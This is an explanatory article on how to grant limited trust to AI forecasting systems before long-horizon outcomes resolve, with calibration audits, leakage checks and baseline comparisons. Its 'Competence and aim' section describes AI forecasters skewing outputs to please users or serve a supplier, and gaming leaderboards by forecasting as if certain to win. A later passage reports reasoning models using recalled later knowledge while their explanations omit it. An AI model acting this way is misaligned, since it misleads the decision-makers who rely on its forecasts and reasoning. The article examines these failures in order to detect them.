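# Granting provisional trust to AI predictors before long-horizon outcomes resolve

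## Why reliance has to be decided before the outcomes are known

An AI forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. If the outcomes are known within weeks, users can compare a few hundred forecasts with what happened before deciding how far to rely on the system. But other forecasts concern outcomes a decade or more away and inform decisions that are due now. The people making those decisions have to choose how far to trust the system before anyone can score its most important forecasts.

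A hypothetical housing association owns 4,000 homes and must choose a heat pump for them in 2026. It can buy an older model with a long and familiar failure record, or a new model that is £750 cheaper per home but that nobody has yet run for 12 years. The association asks an AI forecasting system and its own engineers how likely it is that fewer than a tenth of the new units will fail within 12 years. The AI gives 80% and the engineers give 60%, but nobody will know the outcome until 2038.

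Fitting the new model in every home saves £3 million compared with the older pump. If a tenth or more of the units fail, though, the association expects £10 million of extra repairs and replacements, which would leave it £7 million worse off. The new model is therefore worth buying only if the chance that fewer than a tenth fail is above 70%, since 0.7 × £3m equals 0.3 × £7m. The purchase has an expected gain of £1 million at the AI's estimate of 80% (0.8 × £3m − 0.2 × £7m) and an expected loss of £1 million at the engineers' estimate of 60%.

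So the AI's disagreement with the engineers matters to the decision. If the engineers had said 75%, the AI's 80% would not have changed it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, distinguishes a forecast's quality (how well it matches events) from its value (whether it improves a decision). Its example of a high-quality forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

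AI systems already make forecasts that could take more than a decade to resolve. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an AI system for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence. In that case they could all be wrong together, and we may not find out until 2040.

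### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

The association can ignore the AI until 2038, defer to it completely, or rely on it in part and revise. Suppose the installers fit 1,000 homes a year for four years, and the contract lets the association change models between batches. The table gives expected gains and losses, measured against fitting the older pump everywhere.

| Choice | If the true chance is 80% (the AI is good) | If the true chance is 60% (the AI is bad) |
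|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI: older pump in all 4,000 homes | £0, with £1m of savings forgone | £0 |
| Defer to the AI: new pump in all 4,000 homes | +£1m | −£1m |
| Rely in part: new pump in 1,000 homes, then decide again | +£0.25m, rising to +£1m if the other batches follow | −£0.25m, and no more if the association stops |

People who ignore a capable AI predictor lose the benefits of using it, and that loss is easy to overlook because the benefits never appear. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See call rejecting a capable system "disuse" and relying on one where it fails "misuse". Their examples include paper-mill operators who put the benefits of automated controllers at risk by rejecting them, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

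Partial reliance is valuable because the association can revise its choice later. Suppose it thinks the AI is as likely to be good as bad. Then ignoring the AI and deferring to it both have an expected value of zero, as does the first batch alone. If a year of evidence settled which forecast to believe, the staged plan would be worth 0.5 × £1m − 0.5 × £0.25m, or £375,000, all of it from the freedom to choose again for the remaining 3,000 homes. (Starting with the older pump and switching later would be worth the same at even odds.) This figure is a ceiling, because a year's evidence will never be that decisive. An association that fitted the new pump in a quarter of its homes and never looked at the AI's record again would get none of this value.

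### Forecasts and how to score them

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probability forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. With only two outcomes it shrinks to a single number, such as 80%. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome, here 12 years. Resolution is the point at which the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored, here 2038. (Meteorologists also use "resolution" for a forecaster's ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently, which is a separate idea.)

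The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, summed the squared errors over both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's.

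The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat false certainty. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a log score of minus infinity. Many papers, including Waghmare and Ziegel's, negate the log score so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

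Brier worried that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" by stating whatever would score well instead of what they believed. Both scores remove the incentive to do this. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% worsens the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, like these two, it gives forecasters their best expected result only when they report what they believe.

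A proper score still needs many outcomes to be reliable, which weakens the case for waiting. In 2038 the association will have one yes-or-no outcome. If few pumps have failed, the AI scores 0.04 and the engineers 0.16, and the AI looks like the better forecaster. But suppose the engineers were exactly right and the true chance of this outcome was 60%. The AI would then get the better score more often than not, even though its forecast was wrong. The association would have waited twelve years for one noisy data point about a system that its developer will probably have replaced several times by then.

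### Calibrated and useless

A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the usual definition of calibration, which is that about 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30% probability happen in the long run. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a good heat pump from a bad one. Suppose six of ten earlier models kept their failure rates below 10%. The base rate for meeting that standard, meaning the frequency in comparable past cases, is then 60%. An engineer who gives every model a 60% chance of meeting it is perfectly calibrated, but gives good and bad pumps the same forecast. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting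 tournaments*, call such a forecaster the base rate judge. The engineer's Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

A second engineer gives 80% to five of the models, four of which do well, and 40% to the other five, two of which do well. This engineer is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.20. The 0.04 difference between the two engineers' scores comes entirely from the second engineer's ability to discriminate between models that are more and less likely to do well. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show that the Brier score always splits into a calibration part, which is zero for both engineers, and a "refinement" part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that got the same forecast. They also recall a 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration whatever the weather does, which should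 worry anyone who tests only for calibration.

The better forecaster can look worse calibrated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A sharper forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster appears miscalibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second forecaster, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

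Language models can have the opposite fault: they can distinguish true hypotheses from false ones but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were no better than those of a constant 50% forecast, because their probabilities were systematically too low. This fault is easier to repair than an inability to distinguish true from false, which adjusting the probabilities cannot fix. With enough resolved outcomes, a user can learn, for example, that hypotheses a system rates at 40% are true 60% of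 the time, and correct its probabilities accordingly.

### Provisional trust

Provisional trust means relying on a predictor before its main forecasts can be scored. The reliance is limited in scope, set at a stated level and open to withdrawal. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For a housing association, reliance matters more, because the association can write down what it will do and check later whether it did it.

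Scope is the set of questions and decisions on which the AI's forecasts count. The association might use them only for heat pump failures in homes like its own, and only for the first 1,000 installations. There is evidence for keeping the scope narrow. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. A system with a good record on interest rates may likewise give plausible failure probabilities for compressors without distinguishing those that will break from those that won't. Extending trust to longer horizons is harder still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that trust earned on checkable questions could extend to less checkable ones, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the use of track records on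 long-horizon questions an open problem.

The level is a number for how much the forecast counts within that scope. If the association gives the AI and the engineers equal weight, its working probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, exactly the break-even point, so any more weight on the AI would favour the new pump and any less would favour the old one. Equal weight is only a placeholder here, but stating a figure lets people challenge and revise it.

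Conditions of withdrawal are the events that would lower the level or end the reliance. The association could stop using the AI if its Brier score on short-horizon questions comes out worse than the base rate's, or if the vendor swaps the underlying model. It could also stop if more than 30 of the first 1,000 pumps fail in their first year. (A steady pace that reached a tenth in 12 years would mean about eight.)

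These conditions need to be written down before the forecasts arrive. Astral Codex Ten's blogger also asked the two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, a cause the blogger's own movement was backing. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger declined to defer to them because AI forecasters are probably not good at such questions. That may well be correct, but anyone who disliked the answer would be inclined to say the same thing. Without terms agreed beforehand, an outsider cannot tell whether the blogger rejected the forecasts for that reason or out of dislike for the answer.

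### Competence and aim

De Neufville (2026) judges in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters now come close to the best human ones in tournaments. This is evidence of competence, but it doesn't show whether a given system is trying to be accurate on a given question, meaning that its output is its best estimate and hasn't been altered to serve some other goal. Lee and See similarly distinguish trust based on performance from trust based on purpose, which includes whether the trusted party has a motive to lie.

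An AI can fail on the second count without malice. The pump's manufacturer might supply the forecasting system, or the developer might have trained it to please its users. Competition can also distort forecasts. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each one. They warn that leaderboards could favour AI systems that do the same, for example by betting everything on one election result and forecasting as if it were certain. A proper score gives a forecaster reason to be honest only if its goal is a good average score.

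Trust in an AI's competence and trust in its aims call for different evidence. Poor competence shows up in the scores, and the association can respond by giving the AI less weight. A biased aim may not show up in the scores, because nobody gains from a skewed answer to most test questions, whereas somebody could gain from a skewed answer about which pump to choose for 4,000 homes.

### Where early evidence comes from

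Some of the AI's other forecasts resolve within weeks or months, and the association can score those against human forecasters and against simple or free baselines, such as a base rate or a market price. It can also backtest the AI on past questions, provided the answers do not leak to the system. It can check forecasts for consistency without waiting for any outcomes. For example, the chance that fewer than a tenth of the pumps fail within 12 years cannot exceed the chance that fewer than a tenth fail within 10. The engineers can read the AI's reasons and look for mistakes about compressors. From the first winter on, the association can also see whether the pumps in the first 1,000 homes keep running or start to break down.

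## Auditing calibration on questions that resolve soon

Nobody can score the AI's 12-year forecast before 2038, but the housing association can score several hundred shorter forecasts within a year. An audit does this to a plan:

1. Write questions that resemble the decision in subject and difficulty and that resolve within months.
2. Before asking the AI anything, write down what will count as "yes" or "no" for each question and how the analysis will run.
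3. Record each forecast with its date, the model version, the prompt and the sources the AI used.
4. Score each question on its scheduled date.
5. Group the forecasts into probability bands and compare each band with the share of its events that happened.
6. If the AI's probabilities are off in a regular way, correct them, but only for forecasts like the ones in the audit.

### Choosing the questions

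A model's calibration can differ widely from one subject to another. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put 150 questions in six subjects to four language models. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across probability bands, between how confident a model was and how often it was right. GPT-5's error was 9 points in geopolitics and 26 in sports. Adding recent news articles cut its error in finance from 20 points to 14 but raised it in technology from 23 to 30, so the AI should have the same sources in the audit as it will have in use. (With only 25 questions per subject, all these figures are rough.)

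In their results, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would earn. If all its probabilities had leaned the same way as its answers, the correct answers would have added at most 0.88 × 0.25 to the score and the wrong ones at most 0.12 × 1, for a total of at most 0.34. Some of its probabilities must therefore have leaned the opposite way. The prompt called for a yes-or-no answer and a "confidence", without specifying whether that meant confidence in the answer or in "yes". An auditor should avoid this ambiguity by asking only for the probability that a named event happens.

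Pumps that landlords installed in 2015 will be 12 years old in 2027. The association can ask whether fewer than a tenth of a particular landlord's 2015 units will have failed by then, which is the same kind of outcome it cares about. Many such questions will be too easy, because eleven years of failures are already on record, so it should keep the ones where the count is close to the threshold. Everyone scores well on easy questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b expects a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so an audit of unlikely product recalls would make almost any cautious forecaster look excellent.

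### Fixing the rules first

A resolution rule specifies a source, a date and a threshold, such as "On 31 March 2027, will the landlord's maintenance log show compressor replacements in more than 2% of its pumps?" A single wrong resolution gives a good 99% forecast a Brier score of 0.98, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decides how questions resolved.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters, commits to its analysis before results are known, because afterward someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the answer they prefer. It also limits itself to one main comparison, since the more comparisons it makes, the more likely one is to look impressive by luck. If 100 people each toss a fair coin five times, about three will get five heads. Similarly, if an association tries dozens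 of prompts and reports the best score, that score may partly reflect luck. The association can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and testing it on another.

When a question resolves early, the association should hold the result back until the scheduled date, because early results can make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions asking whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two of the events have happened, and no question can yet have resolved "no". On those two, a forecaster who said 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. Pump failures raise the same problem, because a bad model can cross a failure threshold at any time but a good one passes only at the end.

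Metaculus also hides forecasts while a question is open so that humans and AI systems can't copy each other. The association can do the same by collecting the AI's and the engineers' answers on the same day and not showing either side the other's answers.

### Reading a reliability table

Suppose the association asks the AI 300 questions. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the AI only ever gives one of four probabilities. A reliability table lists each probability next to how often events happened when the AI gave that probability.

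| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Standard error if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 22 | 27.5% | 4.5 points |
| 40% | 60 | 25 | 41.7% | 6.3 points |
| 60% | 60 | 34 | 56.7% | 6.3 points |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72.0% | 4.0 points |

The AI looks overconfident. Events it rates unlikely happen more often than it predicts, and events it rates likely happen less often. In the 80% band, the observed frequency is two standard errors below the forecast. A standard error is the typical distance by which luck alone would move the observed frequency, and luck would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. The two middle bands show nothing unusual.

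A test of the whole record is stronger than a test of any one band. If all 300 of the AI's probabilities were correct, its expected Brier score would be 0.192. Its actual score is 0.222, about 2.7 standard errors worse. The association can check this by simulating the outcomes many times as if every stated probability were correct, and counting how often the score is at least as bad as the AI's. That would happen in fewer than 1% of runs. Metaculus used the same method on its community's forecasts for 64 questions about AI, and concluded that it had too little information to call them either well or badly calibrated.

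### Live questions and backtests

The association has to wait most of a year for the results of a live audit. A backtest gives scores the same day, but they are valid only if the answers don't leak to the model through the questions, the search results or its training.

Paleka and colleagues explain how the choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An AI that gets this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health, because the backtest includes only resolved questions and "yes" could not have resolved before 2026. In two published question sets, at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions revealed their answers this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse, because people have little reason to ask whether a body will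 be found in a trash can on a particular Detroit block unless one was. After training on one such set, a small 2021 language model picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, with no information about the events. The association's staff would run the same risk if they wrote questions about 2024 while remembering which pumps broke down that year. One safeguard is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have resolved by now.

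Search is the second route. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions, with Google's date filter set to exclude anything after each question opened. At least one page still revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some websites had updated old pages without changing the date, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed new headlines in the sidebar of old articles. On 93 questions with a revealing page, a model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. Leakage would inflate accuracy less on average across all questions, because these 93 were the worst affected.

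*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a four-layer defence against leaks: filter searches by date, have a second model remove leaking results, limit the dates on other tools, and block the pages that resolve the questions. Filters don't remove all hindsight. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about its Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only in the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, time-stamped copy of the web instead, although they did not test one.

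The third route is training data. Developers publish a cutoff date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but Paleka and colleagues treat these dates as guidelines. They got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to describe a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi, though they concede that the description may have been a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer hasn't since added newer facts to the model's instructions.

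Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leakage as a pull towards the truth from the forecast a model would make without it. If that forecast is 60% and the event happened, a pull of half the distance gives 80%. The Brier score then falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. They also trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document per question was enough to improve the Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes by about 0.01.

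Auditors often look for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They ran it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still appeared to have memorised answers. Models have more legitimate information about the months near their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse with distance even when nothing has leaked. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff is better evidence of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 on the Brier scale for GPT-5.5 and no significant jump in the other models they tested, though their tests could have missed smaller effects. An auditor with a sound estimate of how much memorisation lowered the Brier score over the whole backtest can add that amount back. A jump at the cutoff can't be used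 for this correction because it describes only the questions near that date.

### Asking a model to forget

An auditor can't rely on telling an AI to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models and 477 questions, about 200 of which had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after all of them. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, they would have scored about equally on both sets, as human forecasters did (0.232 and 0.243), but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. Zhang and Stadie's objection has less force here, because the instruction ruled out recent background knowledge as well as outcomes.

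Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models retain heavily reported events more firmly. Heat pump failures get little coverage, so information about them may leak less, but the association cannot know that in advance.

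Other experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that an instruction to forget worked about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly for a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, not 2021. Reasoning models did far better on these indirect questions, succeeding roughly 50–70% of the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results than plain instructions by using prompts built around recall. But a backtest needs nearly complete forgetting, because even a partial memory helps a lot. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent, and uses software to check the date of each claim in the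 model's reasoning instead. That should catch the leaks a model writes down, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that others never appear in the text.

Backtests are still useful for finding bugs and discarding bad prompts. A 2026 synthesis by Metaculus reports that some systems whose builders relied on strict backtests later did well on live questions, but it lists as an open research question how well backtests predict live scores. The association should base its level of trust on live forecasts.

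### How many questions are enough

If events have a true chance p, the standard error of their observed frequency over n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 forecasts of 80%, this is √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 0.16/0.025² = 256 questions. Only forecasts in the 80% band count, so if the AI gives 80% a third of the time, the audit needs about 770 questions. The 95% range is still about 5 points either side.

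Comparing two forecasters can take far more questions. The association would score both on the same questions and average the differences in their Brier scores. Suppose one forecaster is better by 0.004 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. (The association should replace the assumed 0.1 with the figure from its own first batch.) The standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n, so the difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when n = (1.96 × 0.1/0.004)², or about 2,400 questions.

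An audit of that size would still miss a real gap of 0.004 half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. This replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 and raises the number of questions needed to about 4,900. The better AI systems in one Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question. At that rate, the forecasts would cost an affordable $6,900 or so, but finding 4,900 questions about heat pumps would be difficult.

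Large differences between forecasters take far fewer questions to detect. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by the builder of a forecasting bot, cites a simulation in which an ideal forecaster won 92% of 100-question tournaments against one whose probabilities were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The post estimates that 80% power would take about 200 questions, but a 92% win rate implies closer to 400 under the test used here.

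Real tournaments fit this pattern. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of AI systems trailed Metaculus's professionals by 20 points on the platform's own scale, and 93 questions were enough to show that the professionals were better. In spring 2026, Metaculus found an AI team trailing by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% range from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so either team could have been better. If scores kept varying as much, a 1.25-point gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only after about 800 questions.

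### Why related questions count for less

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by a certain date. If the virus spread, many answers would be "yes", and if it didn't, most would be "no", so a forecaster who guessed right about the spread would get credit on many questions for that one guess. A set of questions about pump failures has the same weakness, since one hard winter could increase failures in every pump model.

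Metaculus gives each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 15 as 3.75. The formula is a rule of thumb, but the auditor can commit to it before the results arrive. If past data show how strongly outcomes within groups are correlated, the auditor can use a standard formula for the effective number of questions, n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of questions, m is the group size and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, 240 questions in groups of ten count as about 86 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the same kind of adjustment in its sample-size formula for comparing models.

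Repeating a question doesn't help much either. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. If the association asks the AI each question ten times, it learns how consistent the answers are, but it still has only one outcome per question to score them against.

Allowing for this could change the result of the 300-question audit. If those questions carried only as much information as 150 independent ones, the AI's Brier score would go from 2.7 standard errors worse than a calibrated forecaster's to 1.9, just short of the usual significance threshold.

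### Correcting the probabilities

If the overconfidence is real, the association can correct for it. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic curve to past forecasts and outcomes. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability q:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))))

The term ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of the stated probability, which is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. With a = 0 and b = 1, the forecast is unchanged. A value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The value of a moves every forecast up or down. The auditor picks the a and b that would have given the past forecasts the best log score.

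For the 300 questions in the table, the best fit is a = −0.02 and b = 0.69. A forecast of 80% becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.94), or 72%. The Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.218, but this overstates the improvement because the association chose a and b to fit these same questions. It should measure the gain on questions it left out of the fit.

Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The binary gain is four times the 0.004 gap used above, so with the same assumed spread, an audit would need about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

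Correcting forecasts with Platt scaling can also make a comparison unfair. Metaculus describes a backtest in which an AI's Brier score was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it, while a human crowd scored 0.0952. The AI beat the crowd only because its developers had corrected its forecasts but not the crowd's.

### When not to correct a long forecast

The curve doesn't justify changing the pump forecast from 80% to 72%, because a and b describe one model version, with one prompt and one set of sources, on one kind of question over a few months. If the vendor changes the model, the association needs to refit the curve. The pump forecast also has a much longer horizon than the audit questions, so its errors may have different causes. Over six months the AI might go wrong by overreacting to news, whereas over 12 years the main danger might be an unnoticed design flaw.

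The value of *a* is especially risky to carry over to long-range forecasts. Few things happen within six months, so an AI that expects too much change will get a negative *a* from short questions. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, the correction would cut the pump forecast from 80% to 71% for a reason unrelated to how pumps age. If the AI were too timid on short questions and the fit gave *b* = 1.3, the correction would instead raise the forecast from 80% to 86%, without any evidence that the AI was too timid about the distant future.

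The association should correct longer forecasts only if a and b stay steady as the horizon grows, and only as far out as it has resolved questions to check. Until it has that evidence, it can leave the AI's forecast at 80% and use the corrected figure of 72% as a stress test. At 72%, the expected gain from fitting the new pump in all 4,000 homes falls from £1 million to £200,000. Even if all 300 questions were independent, the 95% range around 72% would run from about 64% to 79%, which includes the 70% break-even point.

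## Comparing the AI with baselines and with the best human forecasters

The AI's Brier score of 0.222 on the 300 audit questions is hard to judge on its own because it depends partly on how difficult the questions were. The association therefore needs a baseline, a simple or freely available forecast that the AI must beat to add useful information.

The table applies five common baselines to the question "Will more than 2% of this landlord's pumps need a new compressor this winter?"

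| Baseline | Forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often similar landlords passed 2% in past winters | Ignores anything special about this landlord |
| No change | The same result as last winter | Misses turning points |
| Trend | The last few winters' rise or fall continues | Extends temporary runs too far |
| Market price | The going price of a bet on "yes" | Exists for few questions |
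| Expert panel | The median of several engineers' probabilities | Takes time, and experts can share a blind spot |

The "no change" baseline gives a yes or a no, which the association can turn into a probability by counting how often past results repeated. If landlords who exceeded 2% one winter exceeded it again the next winter 70% of the time, the forecast for a landlord who exceeded it last year is 70%. A market price is already close to a probability. If a contract pays £1 when an event happens and sells for 36p, traders put the chance at about 36%. Nobody trades contracts on compressors, so the nearest substitute might be an insurer's quote for an extended warranty, which also has to cover the insurer's costs and profit.

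The association's baseline should be the best forecast it could get cheaply without the AI, and it should be fixed before the audit begins. Even crude rules can be hard to beat, and they did better than individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks.

A skill score measures how far a forecaster improves on the baseline when both answer the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

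Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts no better than the baseline have 0, and worse ones are negative. In the audit, 153 of the 300 events happened, so someone who answered 51% every time would have scored 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. Against that baseline, the AI's skill is 1 − 0.222/0.25 = 0.11, meaning that it removed 11% of the baseline's error. But suppose the engineers scored 0.21 on the same questions. The AI's skill against them would be 1 − 0.222/0.21 = −0.06, and the association would have an AI that beats the base rate and loses to its own staff. (It might still be useful. An AI system called the AIA Forecaster lost to market prices but improved on them when its developers combined the two.)

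The choice of baseline matters just as much for the best human forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared superforecasters with market prices on 57 resolved questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. That gives the superforecasters a skill of 67% against a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17% against the market. Someone who copied the market price would have got nine-tenths of the way from the constant forecast's score to the superforecasters'.

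### How ForecastBench works

Those 57 questions come from *ForecastBench*, a public benchmark introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software writes half of them from public data series. These "dataset questions" have included whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

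On market questions, the institute gives entrants to its main leaderboard the market's price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. They can also search the web, combine several models or use any other tool.

The 39 superforecasters submitted forecasts only once, in July 2024. Today's AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score, and a lower result is better. Suppose the market price is 80%, an AI forecasts 70% and the event happens. The AI's Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.04, so the AI's adjusted score is +0.05. If the market price is 20%, the AI forecasts 30% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. The AI gets a better adjusted score in the second case, even though its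 forecast was further from the truth.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. A new AI can be linked to the superforecasters through older AI models that answered some of the same questions as the new AI and some of the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the comparison for GPT-4.5 depended entirely on such links, because it shared no questions with the superforecasters.

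### The dispute over parity

The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several models to research and forecast each question, and another to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

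The institute tested whether luck could explain the remaining differences in overall accuracy. For each AI, it calculated how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so none of these systems differed significantly from the superforecasters.

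A p-value of 0.14 does not show that the system matches the superforecasters, because a slightly worse system could easily produce the same value. The institute cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical method for comparing AI systems with them gets less reliable with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

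The claim came sooner than the institute's staff had expected. In March 2026, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% range that began in April 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but its objections can be checked. It argues that a fixed set of human forecasts from 2024 is a poor measure of what superforecasters can do now. The people who made those forecasts also worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas the company's forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*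 adds that about eight people answered each question on average, against at least 16 in the company's typical basic commission.

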